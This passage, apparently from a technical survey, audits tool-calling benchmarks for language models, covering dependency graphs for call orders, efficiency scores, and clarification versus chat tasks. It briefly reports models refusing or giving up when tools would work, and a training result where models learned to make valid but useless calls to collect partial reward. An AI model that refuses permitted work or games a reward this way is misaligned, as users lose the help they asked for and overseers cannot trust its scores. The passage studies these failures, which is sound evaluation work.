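τ-bench fares worse in the earlier table, which has crosses for clarification, for chat and for several tasks in one conversation. The first cross contradicts the design of the benchmark, whose agents must get information from a customer. Yu and colleagues say as much in the later paper, where they name proactive questions as an advantage of simulated users, and they replace the doubtful entries with dashes. The cross for several tasks is no easier to defend. A customer who wants a return and two exchanges wants more than one thing done.

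The text of the WildToolBench paper makes stronger claims than its table. It says that version 3's tasks are unrelated to each other and come with complete information. The first claim conflicts with the 15.7%, and the second with the 200 tasks that deliberately withhold a parameter.

HammerBench's comparison table has similar flaws. Wang and colleagues give BFCL a cross for incomplete requests. The cross is correct because the column covers only single turns, but a reader in a hurry will miss that BFCL has a multi-turn group with missing parameters. All seven columns describe things that HammerBench contains, and none covers parallel or serial calls, which it doesn't appear to test. The Tencent tables have columns for those calls but none for users who correct themselves. Neither group includes the other's benchmark or ACEBench, so their claims to be the most complete hold only against the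 benchmarks they chose.

### The gaps that remain

The table below shows the results of the audit. "Separate" means a tester can get a score for the case alone, and "embedded" means the case occurs inside larger tasks without its own score.

| Benchmark | Several calls | Clarification | No call needed | Several tasks in one session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v1 | Parallel: separate | None | No fitting function: separate | None |
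| BFCL v2 | As v1, plus 40 live cases | None | As v1, plus 884 live cases | None |
| BFCL v3 | As v2, plus serial: embedded | 200 conversations: separate group | As v2 | Yes, but not every order of types |
| BFCL v4 | As v3, plus web search | As v3 | As v3 | As v3 |
| τ-bench and τ²-bench | Serial: embedded | Embedded | Refusals: embedded | In some conversations |
| ToolSandbox | Serial: embedded | Possible with its simulated user | Necessary tool missing: separate | No published count |
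| ACEBench | Multi-step work in 50 agent tasks | Incomplete requests: separate category | No published count | Multi-turn group, no count of orders |
| HammerBench | None described | 3,240 incomplete requests, but the model may not ask | No fitting tool: separate | A new request ends the session |
| Multi-Mission Tool Bench | Parallel, serial and mixed: separate | Separate | Separate | Every order of up to four types |
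| WildToolBench | Parallel, serial and mixed: separate | Separate | Separate | Four tasks; every order, by its description |

Existing benchmarks do leave a gap in the order of task types, but the exact figure is unreliable. Only the two Tencent benchmarks were designed to include every order, and nothing in BFCL's four groups suggests that its builders tried to do so. Careful labelling of BFCL's 200 base conversations and the variants that withhold a function or a parameter could settle the number. The long-context variants don't need labelling because they add data without changing the requests.

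The claim needs rewording for serial calls, because BFCL, τ-bench and ToolSandbox all contain them. A model that cannot use one result to make the next call will lose marks in each. But these benchmarks lack a score that separates serial from parallel and mixed work. The Tencent benchmarks have such a score, but it is based on 16 serial tasks, which makes it about as imprecise as BFCL's result for live parallel calls. A builder who cares about the difference will have to write new tasks whichever benchmark they start from.

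Existing benchmarks cover clarification more than the Tencent tables suggest, but their cases are hard to use. BFCL's 200 conversations share their underlying tasks with the base group, so a tester can compare the same task with and without the missing detail. They are the best cases to borrow, provided the builder also scores the clarifying question itself. HammerBench's incomplete requests are also worth borrowing, if the builder changes the instructions and writes new reference answers that allow a question.

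The claim that other benchmarks neglect information left out of a message is true of BFCL, if the 15.7% is even roughly right, but not of HammerBench. HammerBench appeared before WildToolBench and has more than a thousand cases where the user changes one detail and doesn't repeat the others. These cases usually stay within a single function. WildToolBench remains the better source for cases where a detail carries over from one function to another, as when a user asks about the weather in a city and then wants a trip "there".

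WildToolBench also has gaps, which its table omits because it has no columns for them. It reports no separate results for tools that become available halfway through a conversation, users who correct themselves before a call, or actions that only the user can carry out. Anyone building on WildToolBench should add examples of these cases, which can be found in BFCL's missing-function group, HammerBench's corrections and τ²-bench's telecom desk, respectively.

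## Requests that need several calls: building and scoring them

When a task needs several calls, more than one order of calls can be correct. A user who asks for the weather in Beijing and Shanghai doesn't care which city the model looks up first, or whether it looks up both at once. Whoever writes the task has to record which calls depend on the results of others, and the grader has to accept every order that respects those dependencies.

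### Drawing the dependencies

A dependency graph has a node for each call and an arrow from one call to another when the second needs the first one's result. Popescu and colleagues define a call *c*ⱼ as dependent on earlier calls if its arguments have the form *a*ⱼ = φⱼ(*x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₘ), where *x* is the user's request, the *o*'s are the earlier results, and φⱼ is the rule that turns them into arguments. In "Book me a trip on Friday to whichever is warmer today, Beijing or Shanghai", the booking call's φⱼ compares the two cities' temperatures and returns a city.

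A parallel task has no arrows. In a serial task, the arrows join all the calls into one chain. A mixed task, like the trip to the warmer city, has arrows that don't form a single chain.

The formula covers only results that a later call takes as arguments. A call must also wait if an earlier call changes something it relies on, as when one call creates `report.txt` and another sorts it. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* describes a similar case, in which a developer runs a batch of calls in order and skips one because the call before it failed to write a file. The graph needs an arrow for these cases too.

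Yu and colleagues explain their method for Multi-Mission Tool Bench with a small mixed task. A user wants a slide show about the year's most popular film, and the model has four tools. Tool 0 creates the file, tool 1 finds the film ranking, tool 2 gets details of a film, and tool 3 writes the slides. Tool 2 needs the ranking from tool 1, and tool 3 needs both the file and the details:

```
1 → 2 → 3
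        ↑
        0
```

Suppose the reference answer is just the list 0, 1, 2, 3. A model finds the ranking first, then creates the file and gets the details at the same time, and finally writes the slides. This is correct and saves a step, but a grader that requires the listed order will fail it. Partial credit doesn't solve the problem. According to Yu and colleagues, two earlier benchmarks, WorfBench and TaskBench, annotate a single best path and score how similar the model's path is to it. A correct answer in another order can therefore still lose marks.

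### Listing every valid order

Both Tencent benchmarks list all the valid orders in advance. The procedure works as follows:

1. Find the calls with no unmet dependency.
2. Choose any non-empty subset of them and make it the next step.
3. Remove those calls from the graph, along with their arrows.
4. Repeat until no calls are left, then go back and try every other choice of subset.

In the slide-show task, tools 0 and 1 are available at the start, so the first step can be 0 alone, 1 alone, or both together. If the model starts with 0, only 1 is available next, then 2, then 3. Starting with both leaves 2 and then 3. Starting with 1 makes tool 2 available alongside 0, and the model can call 0 first, 2 first, or both at once. This gives five paths (square brackets enclose one step):

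- [0] → [1] → [2] → [3]
- [1] → [0] → [2] → [3]
- [1] → [2] → [0] → [3]
- [1] → [0, 2] → [3]
- [0, 1] → [2] → [3]

All five make four calls. The last two take only three steps, which is the minimum.

As the model works, the grader discards the paths that don't match its calls. If the model calls tool 1 first, only the three paths that begin with [1] remain. If it then calls tool 0 alone, one path remains, and the model can still complete the task, but no longer in three steps. A call that fits none of the remaining paths ends the attempt.

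The pseudocode that Yu and colleagues published for WildToolBench wrongly discards some valid paths. It keeps a finished path only if the path's length equals either the number of calls or the length of the annotated answer. If three independent weather calls are annotated as a single step, for example, this rule keeps the paths with one or three steps but drops those with two, such as Beijing first and then the other two cities together. If the benchmark's software follows the pseudocode, it marks some correct answers as wrong. Builders shouldn't copy the rule, which is also unnecessary because in a graph without cycles a path can run out of available calls only when it already contains all of them.

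Two independent calls have 3 valid paths, three have 13, four have 75 and six have 4,683. A grader can avoid listing them all by checking, as each step arrives, that every call is in the reference and that everything it depends on happened in an earlier step. The minimum number of steps is the number of calls in the longest chain of dependent calls, because each call in that chain needs its own step and the model can make all the other calls during those steps. In the slide-show task, the longest chain is 1, 2, 3, so the minimum is three steps.

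Both methods depend on accurate arrows, which people draw by hand in both Tencent benchmarks. An unnecessary arrow from 0 to 1 would reject four of the five valid paths. A missing arrow from 0 to 3 would add two paths in which the model writes the slides before the file exists, and one of them, [1] → [2] → [0, 3], would count as a shortest path. Running each listed path on working tools would expose missing arrows. To catch unnecessary ones, a second annotator can try to justify every arrow.

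A benchmark that accepts every valid order of calls can still reject correct solutions. A model might use a different tool that returns the same film details, or make one extra, harmless lookup. Either would end the attempt in the Tencent benchmarks. Some tasks also have no fixed graph, as when the model should try a second hotel only if the first is full. Grading the final state can handle many of these cases.

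### Measuring efficiency and partial progress

Yu and colleagues report two scores besides accuracy. The *optimal path rate* is the share of tasks that the model completes in the fewest possible steps. The *accomplish progress rate*, or progress rate, is the share of required calls that the model makes correctly before its path ends. Three invented attempts at the slide show illustrate the difference:

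| Attempt | Correct? | Fewest steps? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] → [2] → [3] | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| [1] → [0] → [2] → [3] | Yes | No | 4 of 4 |
| [0, 1] → [3], skipping the film details | No | No | 2 of 4 |

Together, these attempts have an accuracy of 67%, an optimal path rate of 33% and a progress rate of 83%.

WildToolBench calculates the optimal path rate only for parallel and mixed tasks, since a serial task has a single valid path. It calculates the progress rate for serial and mixed tasks. The published percentages are consistent with 53 required calls in the serial tasks and 544 in the mixed ones, so mixed tasks carry 91% of the weight in the overall progress rate.

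### Results by structure

Among the models in WildToolBench's main table, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on both tasks with several calls (43.75% accuracy) and mixed tasks (25%). The full results for 57 models add GPT-4.1, which was slightly better overall at 44.14%. These models are from 2024 and 2025.

The table below converts some of the published percentages into numbers of tasks. The last column is a new calculation, which divides the number of tasks completed in the fewest steps by the number of tasks solved.

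| Model | Parallel, of 157 | Serial, of 16 | Mixed, of 84 | Progress rate | Solved parallel and mixed tasks done in the fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 4 | 17 | 46% | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 5 | 21 | 48% | 103 of 107 (96%) |
| o1 | 80 | 2 | 18 | 37% | 96 of 98 (98%) |
| xLAM-2-70B | 78 | 2 | 14 | 45% | 48 of 92 (52%) |
| o3 | 76 | 5 | 20 | 56% | 1 of 96 (1%) |
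| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 10 | 21 | 64% | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 6 | 14 | 39% | 78 of 82 (95%) |

The serial column has too few tasks to rank most of these models. GPT-5 had the best serial score in the main table, 37.5%, but one more correct answer would have put Claude Sonnet 4 level with it. Even the gap between GPT-5's six tasks and o1's two could be luck. In the case most favourable to GPT-5, it solved both of o1's tasks and four others. Two equally good models would still produce a four-to-nil split, in either direction, one time in eight.

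Results from the older benchmark, which seems to share many of these tasks, are another reason for caution. GPT-4o solved three of the 16 serial tasks in that benchmark and five in WildToolBench, a difference of 12.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 led the older results on serial tasks with 33.33%. Each of 16 tasks is worth 6.25 points, and 33.33 isn't a multiple of that, so Yu and colleagues can't have scored DeepSeek-R1 on the same 16 tasks as the other models.

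Group size also affects the overall ranking, because structures with more tasks carry more weight. Parallel tasks make up about 61% of the total, so the overall score mainly measures parallel calls. If each structure had equal weight, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would lead these seven models with 44%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 37%. But that ranking depends heavily on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten serial tasks, each of which moves its equal-weight average by two points. Neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a model for serial work.

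The low scores on mixed tasks are more reliable because they come from 84 tasks, but they don't show that mixing structures makes the tasks hard. Mixed tasks may be harder simply because they are longer, with about 6.5 calls on average compared with about 3.3 in serial tasks. If every call in a task had the same chance of being right, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracies would imply roughly 81% accuracy per call in mixed tasks and 70% in serial ones.

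The optimal path rate has a similar problem. A model can't complete a task efficiently without completing it, so the rate can never exceed accuracy on the same tasks. The highest rate in the main table was 42.74%, and Yu and colleagues conclude that models could become much more efficient. But Claude Sonnet 4, the model with that score, used the fewest steps in 96% of the parallel and mixed tasks it solved, and its main problem was getting the calls right. Dividing by the number of solved tasks separates efficiency from accuracy. By that measure, xLAM-2-70B, a model specialised in tool calling, took extra steps in about half of its successes.

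### Models that make one call at a time

OpenAI's o3 solved 48% of the parallel tasks, but its optimal path rate was only 0.41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44% and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 39%, and both had an optimal path rate of zero. Judged by that rate alone, these three models would look no better than models that can barely call tools.

In a purely parallel task, the shortest path has one step that contains every call. A model that solves the task without getting credit for efficiency has spread its calls over at least two steps. If the task has two calls, the model made them one at a time. If it has three or more, the model could also have grouped some of them, but a model that sometimes grouped calls would be expected to group all of them now and then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never grouped all its calls in 90 solved tasks, and o3 did so once in 96, so both almost certainly made their calls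 one at a time.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the cause was mainly the model. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, this model may be less likely to make parallel calls even when they are left enabled, while Claude 4 models make them readily by default. WildToolBench's results fit this account. Yu and colleagues used each model's native call format with default settings, and Claude Sonnet 4 grouped its calls almost every time.

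Even so, the zero doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to recognise which calls were independent. Anthropic recommends giving it a "batch tool", an extra function whose only purpose is to hold several calls to other functions, and found that the model uses it when available. The model could evidently group calls, but usually didn't in the ordinary format.

The evidence about o3 and o4-mini comes mostly from OpenAI's developer forum and points to the interface, though less firmly. In *Parallel Tool-use Documentation for API models?*, a developer reports that GPT-4o made parallel calls in tests but o3 did not. *What models support parallel_tool_calls, and when to use it?* reports that o4-mini returns an "unsupported parameter" error for the setting that controls parallel calls. In *O3-mini API with tools only ever returns 1 tool no matter prompt*, a developer compared what two models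 receive from OpenAI's software and reports that GPT-4.1-mini gets a special wrapper for sending several calls together, while o4-mini doesn't. Without such a wrapper, a model may have no way to make two calls in one step, however well it understands the task.

Microsoft, which also offers these models, has a feature table that marks parallel calls as unavailable for the entire o-series, which includes o1, o3 and o4-mini. But its launch announcement, *o3 and o4 mini unlock enterprise agent workflows with next level reasoning*, lists parallel calling as a feature of both o3 and o4-mini. The table is also hard to reconcile with WildToolBench's results for o1, which used the fewest steps in 96 of the 98 parallel and mixed tasks it solved. Perhaps the testers accessed o1 through a different interface.

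A different explanation, from OpenAI guidance quoted in *Reasoning models do not call functions in parallel?*, is that reasoning models may call functions in series because some steps depend on earlier results. But the developer who quotes it also saw serial calls where there was no obvious dependency, and the o1 and GPT-5 results show that reasoning models can group their calls.

A batch tool would help settle the question. If o3 put independent calls into it, the interface would be the likely cause of its score. If o3 kept making single calls, the model would be a more plausible cause. The grader would have to unpack each batch before matching the calls, or it would reject the batch as an unknown function.

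Newer models still vary by prompt in whether they make several calls at once. Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook*, whose 2026 example uses Claude Sonnet 5.5, warns that a model may make its calls one at a time on some prompts. In the recorded run, the model returns all the needed calls in one turn, so the batch tool is optional.

### When efficiency should count

Fewer steps save time because the application has to send the conversation back to the model after each step. If every step took 2 seconds, the slide show would take 6 seconds on a shortest path and 8 otherwise. Nine independent lookups followed by one final call would take 4 seconds if the model requested all the lookups in one step, and 20 seconds if it made one call per step.

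*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model first writes a dependency graph and ordinary software then runs each call as soon as its inputs are ready. The baseline was ReAct, a common method in which the model makes one call and uses the result to choose the next. On questions that needed two independent searches, the new system was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct. Across the tests the paper summarises, it was up to 3.7 times as fast and cost up to 6.7 times less. These figures include savings from planning once instead of after every result, so a model that simply groups its calls may save less.

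A benchmark should reward fewer steps when the user would notice the delay or the developer pays for the extra rounds, provided the interface lets every tested model group its calls. It should not reward fewer steps when making calls in order protects the user. Anthropic tells developers to run batches of mouse and keyboard actions in sequence and stop at the first failure, because later actions may make no sense on the wrong screen. Similarly, waiting to see whether a payment has gone through before sending a confirmation email is a sensible precaution, so the graph should have an arrow between those two calls.

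A benchmark should also score efficiency separately from accuracy. The optimal path rate counts both a failure and a slow success as zero, so a developer can't tell from it which problem to fix. The benchmark should report accuracy first, then the share of solved tasks completed in the fewest steps, and note whether each model's interface allowed parallel calls. It should count unnecessary calls separately, because a model can make ten useless calls in one step.

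### Benchmarks that control the difficulty

WildToolBench can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of length, because its mixed tasks contain more calls than its serial ones. A builder can avoid this by choosing the graph first and writing the task to fit it.

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, automate this approach in FuncBenchGen. Their program generates a graph with a chosen depth and chosen numbers of required functions and distractors (functions the task doesn't need). It gives every function a meaningless name, such as `func_yep`, and every variable a random three-digit value. The model gets the function descriptions and some starting values, but not the graph, and has to find the value of a target variable. Because the program creates the tasks at test time, no model can have been trained on them.

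FuncBenchGen accepts any order of calls that leads to the right value, and it allows up to twice the necessary number of calls. A function that receives incorrect inputs returns a random number without warning, so an early mistake can spread unnoticed.

GPT-5, the best of the seven models tested, solved 72.5% of tasks with five required calls, 38.2% with ten and 15.0% with 20. Maekawa and colleagues see this as a sign of limited planning depth, but length alone could explain much of the fall. If every call had the same chance of being right, 38.2% over ten calls would imply about 91% per call and 14.6% over 20 calls, close to the measured 15.0%.

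Depth affects difficulty even when the number of calls stays the same. With ten required calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of tasks when nine functions fed directly into the tenth (a star-shaped graph), but fewer than 30% for most graphs with longer chains. The success rate rose slightly when the calls formed a single chain or nearly did, perhaps because there were fewer branches to track. The star-shaped graph has more than seven million valid paths, so a grader shouldn't list them.

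Distractors hurt performance most when they could take a value from the real solution as input. In the slide-show task, an example would be a tool that takes a film's title and returns its soundtrack. Unconnected distractors hurt performance less, and GPT-5 even scored higher with them than with no distractors. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that the extra functions made it more careful, but the condition without distractors had only a third as many tasks, so the difference may also be due to chance.

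In the logs, 80% of GPT-5's faulty calls used a variable whose value it hadn't yet found, and the other 20% used a wrong value for a variable it already had. GPT-5 never called a function that didn't exist. In one failed task, it obtained the correct value in its fifth call but used a distractor's output instead in its ninth.

Maekawa and colleagues then changed each function's output to repeat all the values found so far, which added no new information. GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five calls still rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The percentages fit a set of 80 tasks, so GPT-5 completed about 15 more. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, improved little or got slightly worse. Part of GPT-5's difficulty was evidently keeping track of values, and a benchmark's results can depend on how much earlier output its tools repeat. Every model should therefore get the same output format.

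DepthBench is more realistic. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, wrote its 1,710 requests and 163 working tools by hand, then sorted the requests by depth from 0, where no tool fits, to 6. In a dependent task, for example, a user might ask for the weather at the destination of their next flight. The distractor tools resemble the right tools in their inputs and outputs.

| | FuncBenchGen | DepthBench |
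|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Generated graphs | Handwritten requests |
| Tools | Meaningless names, random values | Modelled on common services |
| Two calls in a chain | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| Largest published test | 40 required calls | 6 calls |
| Main use | Isolating one cause of difficulty | Testing recognisable requests |

DepthBench needs a more precise definition of depth. Kulkarni and colleagues define it as the length of the longest chain of tools, but also describe depths 1 to 6 as one to six calls. A task with one call, then three independent calls, then a final call has five calls but a longest chain of three, so it could belong at depth 3 or depth 5.

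GPT-5, with three worked examples in its prompt, scored between 88% and 97% on DepthBench at depths 2 to 5, and 60% at depth 6. The drop at depth 6 may not reflect a sudden limit, because the published scores are consistent with a test set of only ten tasks at depth 5 and ten at depth 6, which would give a margin of error of about ±30 points at each. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored zero at every depth from 2 to 6 without examples, and 72% at depth 2 with them. An unfamiliar answer format may explain much of that difference, so a benchmark builder should include examples before concluding that a model can't combine calls.

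Kulkarni and colleagues also used DepthBench to study training, using several reward schemes for Qwen3-8B. The model trained with a scheme that compared its calls with a reference path scored 15% at depth 2, 17% at depth 3, 24% at depth 4 and zero beyond that. They attribute these results to the reference path penalising valid alternatives. However, another scheme used no reference path and rewarded only the format, the match with the tools' descriptions and the final answer. The model trained with it scored almost the same, with 15%, 20%, 22% and zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that fixed paths caused the failure, although the slide-show example does show that they are unfair for grading.

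Their full scheme also rewarded calls that ran without errors, and the trained model reached at least 90% at every depth. The correct answer earned half of the maximum reward. When that share was smaller, models learned to make valid calls that didn't answer the question. A benchmark that gives generous partial credit for progress could favour the same behaviour.

A benchmark builder can do both, fixing the graphs as FuncBenchGen does and writing realistic requests for them as DepthBench does. For example, every task could need six calls, with a longest chain of one, two, four or six. One hundred tasks for each length would give a margin of about ±10 points, and the number of calls could not explain any large difference between the groups.

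## Whether the model calls, asks or simply replies

Before choosing which calls to make, a model has to decide whether to make any. It may call a tool when it shouldn't, for example by booking a trip for today because the user gave no date. It may also fail to call one when it should, for example by asking for a date the user has already given. A model can avoid either error completely by always making the other, since a model that never calls a tool never makes a call it shouldn't. A benchmark therefore needs cases of both kinds, with separate scores.

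### The cases and the correct responses

Suppose the assistant has `get_weather`, `book_trip` and a tool that searches the user's calendar.

| Case | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| A required detail is missing everywhere | "Book me a trip to Shanghai" | Ask for the departure date |
| The detail is in an earlier turn | "How about Shanghai?", after a question about today's weather in Beijing | Call `get_weather` for Shanghai and today |
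| A tool can supply the detail | "Book me a trip to Shanghai for the day of Ana's wedding" | Find the wedding in the calendar, then book |
| The request is ambiguous | "What's the weather in Springfield today?" | Ask which Springfield, unless the conversation settles it |
| The value cannot be right | "Book me a trip to Shanghai on 31 April" | Point out that April has 30 days and ask for another date |
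| No tool fits | "Cancel the trip I booked yesterday" | Explain that the assistant can't cancel trips, and make no call |
| The question needs no tool | "How far ahead of London is Shanghai in winter?" | Answer "eight hours" |
| Small talk | "Nice weather today!" | Reply briefly, without a call |

The user's message lacks a detail in each of the first three cases, but the cases test different skills. A model that asks the user for the date of Ana's wedding has noticed that the date is missing, but not that it could look it up in the calendar. Hwang and colleagues show a similar case from ToolSandbox, in which the model has to look up the date of a holiday with one tool before it can use another.

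A builder can make good test cases in pairs. The builder writes a complete request, such as "Book me a trip to Shanghai on Friday", then makes a second version without the date and keeps "Friday" as the user's answer if the model asks for it. Both versions have the same tools and end in the same booking. Only a model that books the first immediately and asks for the date in the second can tell the two apart. Booking immediately in both means the model guessed the date, while asking in both means it asks even when nothing is missing. The same method works for the other cases. Removing `book_trip` from the tools turns the complete request into one that no tool fits, and changing "What's the weather in Beijing today?" to "Nice weather today!" turns a request that needs a call into small talk.

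WildToolBench's clarification tasks may leave out more information than most incomplete requests from real users. Yu and colleagues instructed the language model that generated the tasks to omit all the information the tool requires and keep only optional details. For `book_trip`, the request might be "I'd like a trip with a four-star hotel", with no destination or date. But in the same instructions they also describe leaving only "some" of the required parameters unclear, so the number of missing details probably varies. Builders should record this number for each task, because a model may detect that all the required details are missing but fail to detect when only one is.

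For chat, the instructions asked for casual conversation related to the tools' subject but not to their functions. With a weather tool, this might be "Why do people talk about the weather so much?" Such tasks are a better test than a plain greeting because they share the tools' subject, but they don't replace requests that no tool fits.

### Results on clarification and chat

The best of the 57 models in WildToolBench passed 52.34% of the clarification tasks, while several reached about 95% on chat. The table gives percentages for eight of the models, all from 2024 and 2025.

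| Model | Single call | Clarification | Chat | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.64 | 52.34 | 94.92 | 61.04 |
| o1 | 54.30 | 48.05 | 93.75 | 58.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.16 | 41.80 | 80.47 | 56.54 |
| Grok 4 | 59.38 | 33.59 | 66.02 | 50.10 |
| GPT-5 | 46.09 | 31.64 | 84.38 | 49.12 |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.45 | 28.91 | 64.84 | 48.73 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 58.59 | 9.38 | 34.38 | 31.74 |
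| Hammer2.1-1.5B | 4.69 | 1.17 | 96.09 | 25.88 |

A model's skill at making calls is a poor guide to whether it will ask or simply reply when it should. xLAM-2-70B had the highest score of all 57 models on single calls, but it passed fewer than three in ten clarification tasks. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5 did better than Gemini 2.0 Thinking on single calls but far worse on both clarification and chat.

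Letting a model reason in writing before it answers doesn't reliably help either. Yu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently outperform others, but their clarification scores don't support this. Of the nine models that appear in the full results both with and without reasoning, five had higher clarification accuracy with it and four had lower. Doubao-1.5 rose from 9% to 27%, while Doubao-1.6 fell from 31% to 19%. In the Qwen3 family, the four smallest models improved, and the three largest got slightly worse, each by an amount small enough to be chance.

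### The model that never calls

Hammer2.1-1.5B had the highest chat score, 96.09%, but solved only 12 of the 256 single-call tasks. It is a small model that seldom makes a call, which is usually right in a chat task, so it would look excellent in a test made up only of chat.

A program that never called a tool and always gave a pleasant reply could pass all 256 chat tasks and no others, for an overall accuracy of 256 / 1,024 = 25%. Hammer2.1-1.5B scored only slightly higher, at 25.88%, by passing 246 chat tasks and 19 others.

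The baseline depends on the grader as well as the mix of tasks. If WildToolBench accepted any reply without a call as a clarifying question, the same program would also pass the 256 clarification tasks and score 50%, more than GPT-5's 49.12%. In BFCL version 4, a program that never calls a function would get full marks on the requests that no function fits, which count for 10% of the overall score.

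Multi-Mission Tool Bench has similar examples. Yu and colleagues report that gorilla-openfunctions-v2, a model built specifically for function calling, scored 90.63% on chat and 2.34% on single calls. o1 had the best clarification score, 45.70%. The two benchmarks seem to share many tasks, so these results are weak confirmation, but they do show that more than one model has the problem.

Every benchmark should include the scores of a program that never calls a tool and one that always does. A program that always calls a tool fails every chat task, so with equal numbers of each task type it can score at most 75% overall, or 50% if clarification tasks require a question before the call. Chat accuracy should be reported next to single-call accuracy, because a model can do well on both only by recognizing which requests need a tool.

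### Cautious and eager models

Yu and colleagues describe two ways of failing, "cautious" and "eager". Their cautious example is Gemini 2.0 Thinking, in which refusals account for 24.56% of errors and errors labelled "wrong name / missing info" for 8.02%. For Grok 4, their eager example, the shares are 3.72% and 24.07%.

These figures are percentages of each model's total errors, as Yu and colleagues say on the benchmark's website, so they don't mean that Gemini refused a quarter of its tasks. A share can be high because the model makes many errors of one kind or because it makes few of the others. Refusals make up a smaller share of Doubao-1.5's errors (15.16%) than of Gemini 2.0 Thinking's, but Doubao-1.5 refused more often because it made 699 errors in total and Gemini made 399.

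Multiplying each share by the model's number of errors gives counts that can be compared:

| Model | All errors | Refusal | Wrong name / missing info | "Wrong refusal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 399 | 98 | 32 | 13 |
| o1 | 422 | 129 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 445 | 42 | 87 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 511 | 19 | 123 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 521 | 83 | 68 | 36 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 699 | 106 | 220 | 149 |

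The counts confirm the contrast between Gemini and Grok. They also show that the same model can call tools both too rarely and too readily. Doubao-1.5 refused about as often as Gemini but made far more errors by calling too readily. It is poor at judging when to call, so telling it to call less wouldn't fix the problem.

The "wrong refusal" label seems to mark chat tasks in which the model should have declined to use a tool but used one anyway. For 12 of the 16 models in the main results, the number of errors with this label equals the number of failed chat tasks. Both numbers are 87 for Grok 4, 50 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for Gemini. For the other four models, the number of errors with this label is somewhat lower. "Refusal" and "wrong refusal" therefore seem to be opposite errors, so adding them together would not measure caution.

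### What WildToolBench's clarification score measures

In clarification tasks, the grader might check only that the model made no call, or that it asked for the right detail, or that it finished the task after the user answered. The published scores make the first unlikely, because Hammer2.1-1.5B made no call on most tasks that needed one, yet passed only 3 of 256 clarification tasks.

Three other facts suggest that a pass on a clarification task requires a correct call after the user's answer. In Multi-Mission Tool Bench, Yu and colleagues define this type of task as using tools after clarifying their parameters. WildToolBench sessions have four tasks but average 5.27 turns, and the extra 1.27 turns are about what one would expect if each clarification task included at least one answer from the user. No model did noticeably better on clarification than on single calls, which makes sense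 if a clarification task contains a question followed by a call.

If so, the accuracy is roughly the share of tasks in which the model asked, multiplied by the share of those in which it then made the right call:

clarification accuracy ≈ P(asks) × P(correct call after the answer)

If we substitute single-call accuracy for the second factor, Gemini 2.0 Thinking would have asked in about 92% of the tasks (52.34 / 56.64).

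We can check this estimate against the error counts. If "wrong name / missing info" mostly means making a call when the model should have asked, Gemini's 32 such errors imply that it avoided calling too early in 224 of the 256 clarification tasks, or 88%. The table shows the same comparison for other models.

| Model | Clarification accuracy | Asked, estimated from accuracies | Asked, estimated from error counts |
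|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 52% | 92% | 88% |
| o1 | 48% | 88% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 69% | 73% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 57% | 52% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 29% | 45% | 37% |
| Doubao-1.5 | 9% | 16% | 14% |

The two estimates differ by at most about 11 points across the 16 models in the main results, which is surprisingly close for such rough assumptions. This changes how to read the 52.34%. Gemini 2.0 Thinking probably detected most of the gaps and lost most of its marks on the calls that followed. GPT-5 and Grok 4 have similar clarification scores, but GPT-5 seems to have asked more often and then made more mistakes in its calls. Doubao-1.5 hardly ever asked. A developer would need to fix a different fault in each of these models.

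These are still estimates, and a model that doesn't call a tool may not have asked a good question. Yu and colleagues released the models' full transcripts, so anyone who plans to rely on the scores can count the questions directly.

A builder can also test the grader itself. According to the Yu and colleagues software page, a program called `wtb.eval_runner` scores a model's results after the run. Feeding it a few handwritten results for one clarification task would show what it checks:

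- a question about the missing detail, then the correct call;
- an irrelevant question, then the correct call;
- a question about the missing detail, then no call;
- an immediate call with a guessed value.

Only the first should pass. The second is the most doubtful. In a related benchmark from an overlapping team, Tencent Hunyuan's *C^3-Bench*, the grader compares the name of the model's tool with the reference answer at each step to decide whether to continue. This comparison doesn't check what the model asked. If the user's next message is "Friday" regardless of the question, a model could ask about the hotel, learn the date by luck and get full marks.

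### Other tests of the same decision

Hwang and colleagues used 207 ToolSandbox scenarios, some of which lack a necessary tool, to study ways to help models choose tools. Their results show how easily a score can favour one side of this decision. When they always suggested the correct next tool, choosing the wrong tool caused only 4% of the remaining failures, and the most common failure was giving up.

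They also added one sentence to the model's instructions, telling it not to answer or give up before trying the available tools. The average score of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 0.579 to 0.645, and that of Google's small Gemma 4 E4B rose from 0.588 to 0.621. Mistral Small 3.2 also improved, from 0.545 to 0.594, though that gain could be due to chance. In the scenarios that changed from failure to success, the models made about two to three times as many calls as before.

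The sentence evidently corrected some excessive caution, but it would be poor advice in the scenarios with a missing tool, where the model should recognise that it can't help. Those scenarios don't penalise every irrelevant call, so a model can make more of them without losing the marks it should. A developer who saw only the higher average might adopt the sentence and get an assistant that tries every tool on a request none of them can fulfil. Reporting the missing-tool scenarios separately, and counting the needless calls in them, would reveal this.

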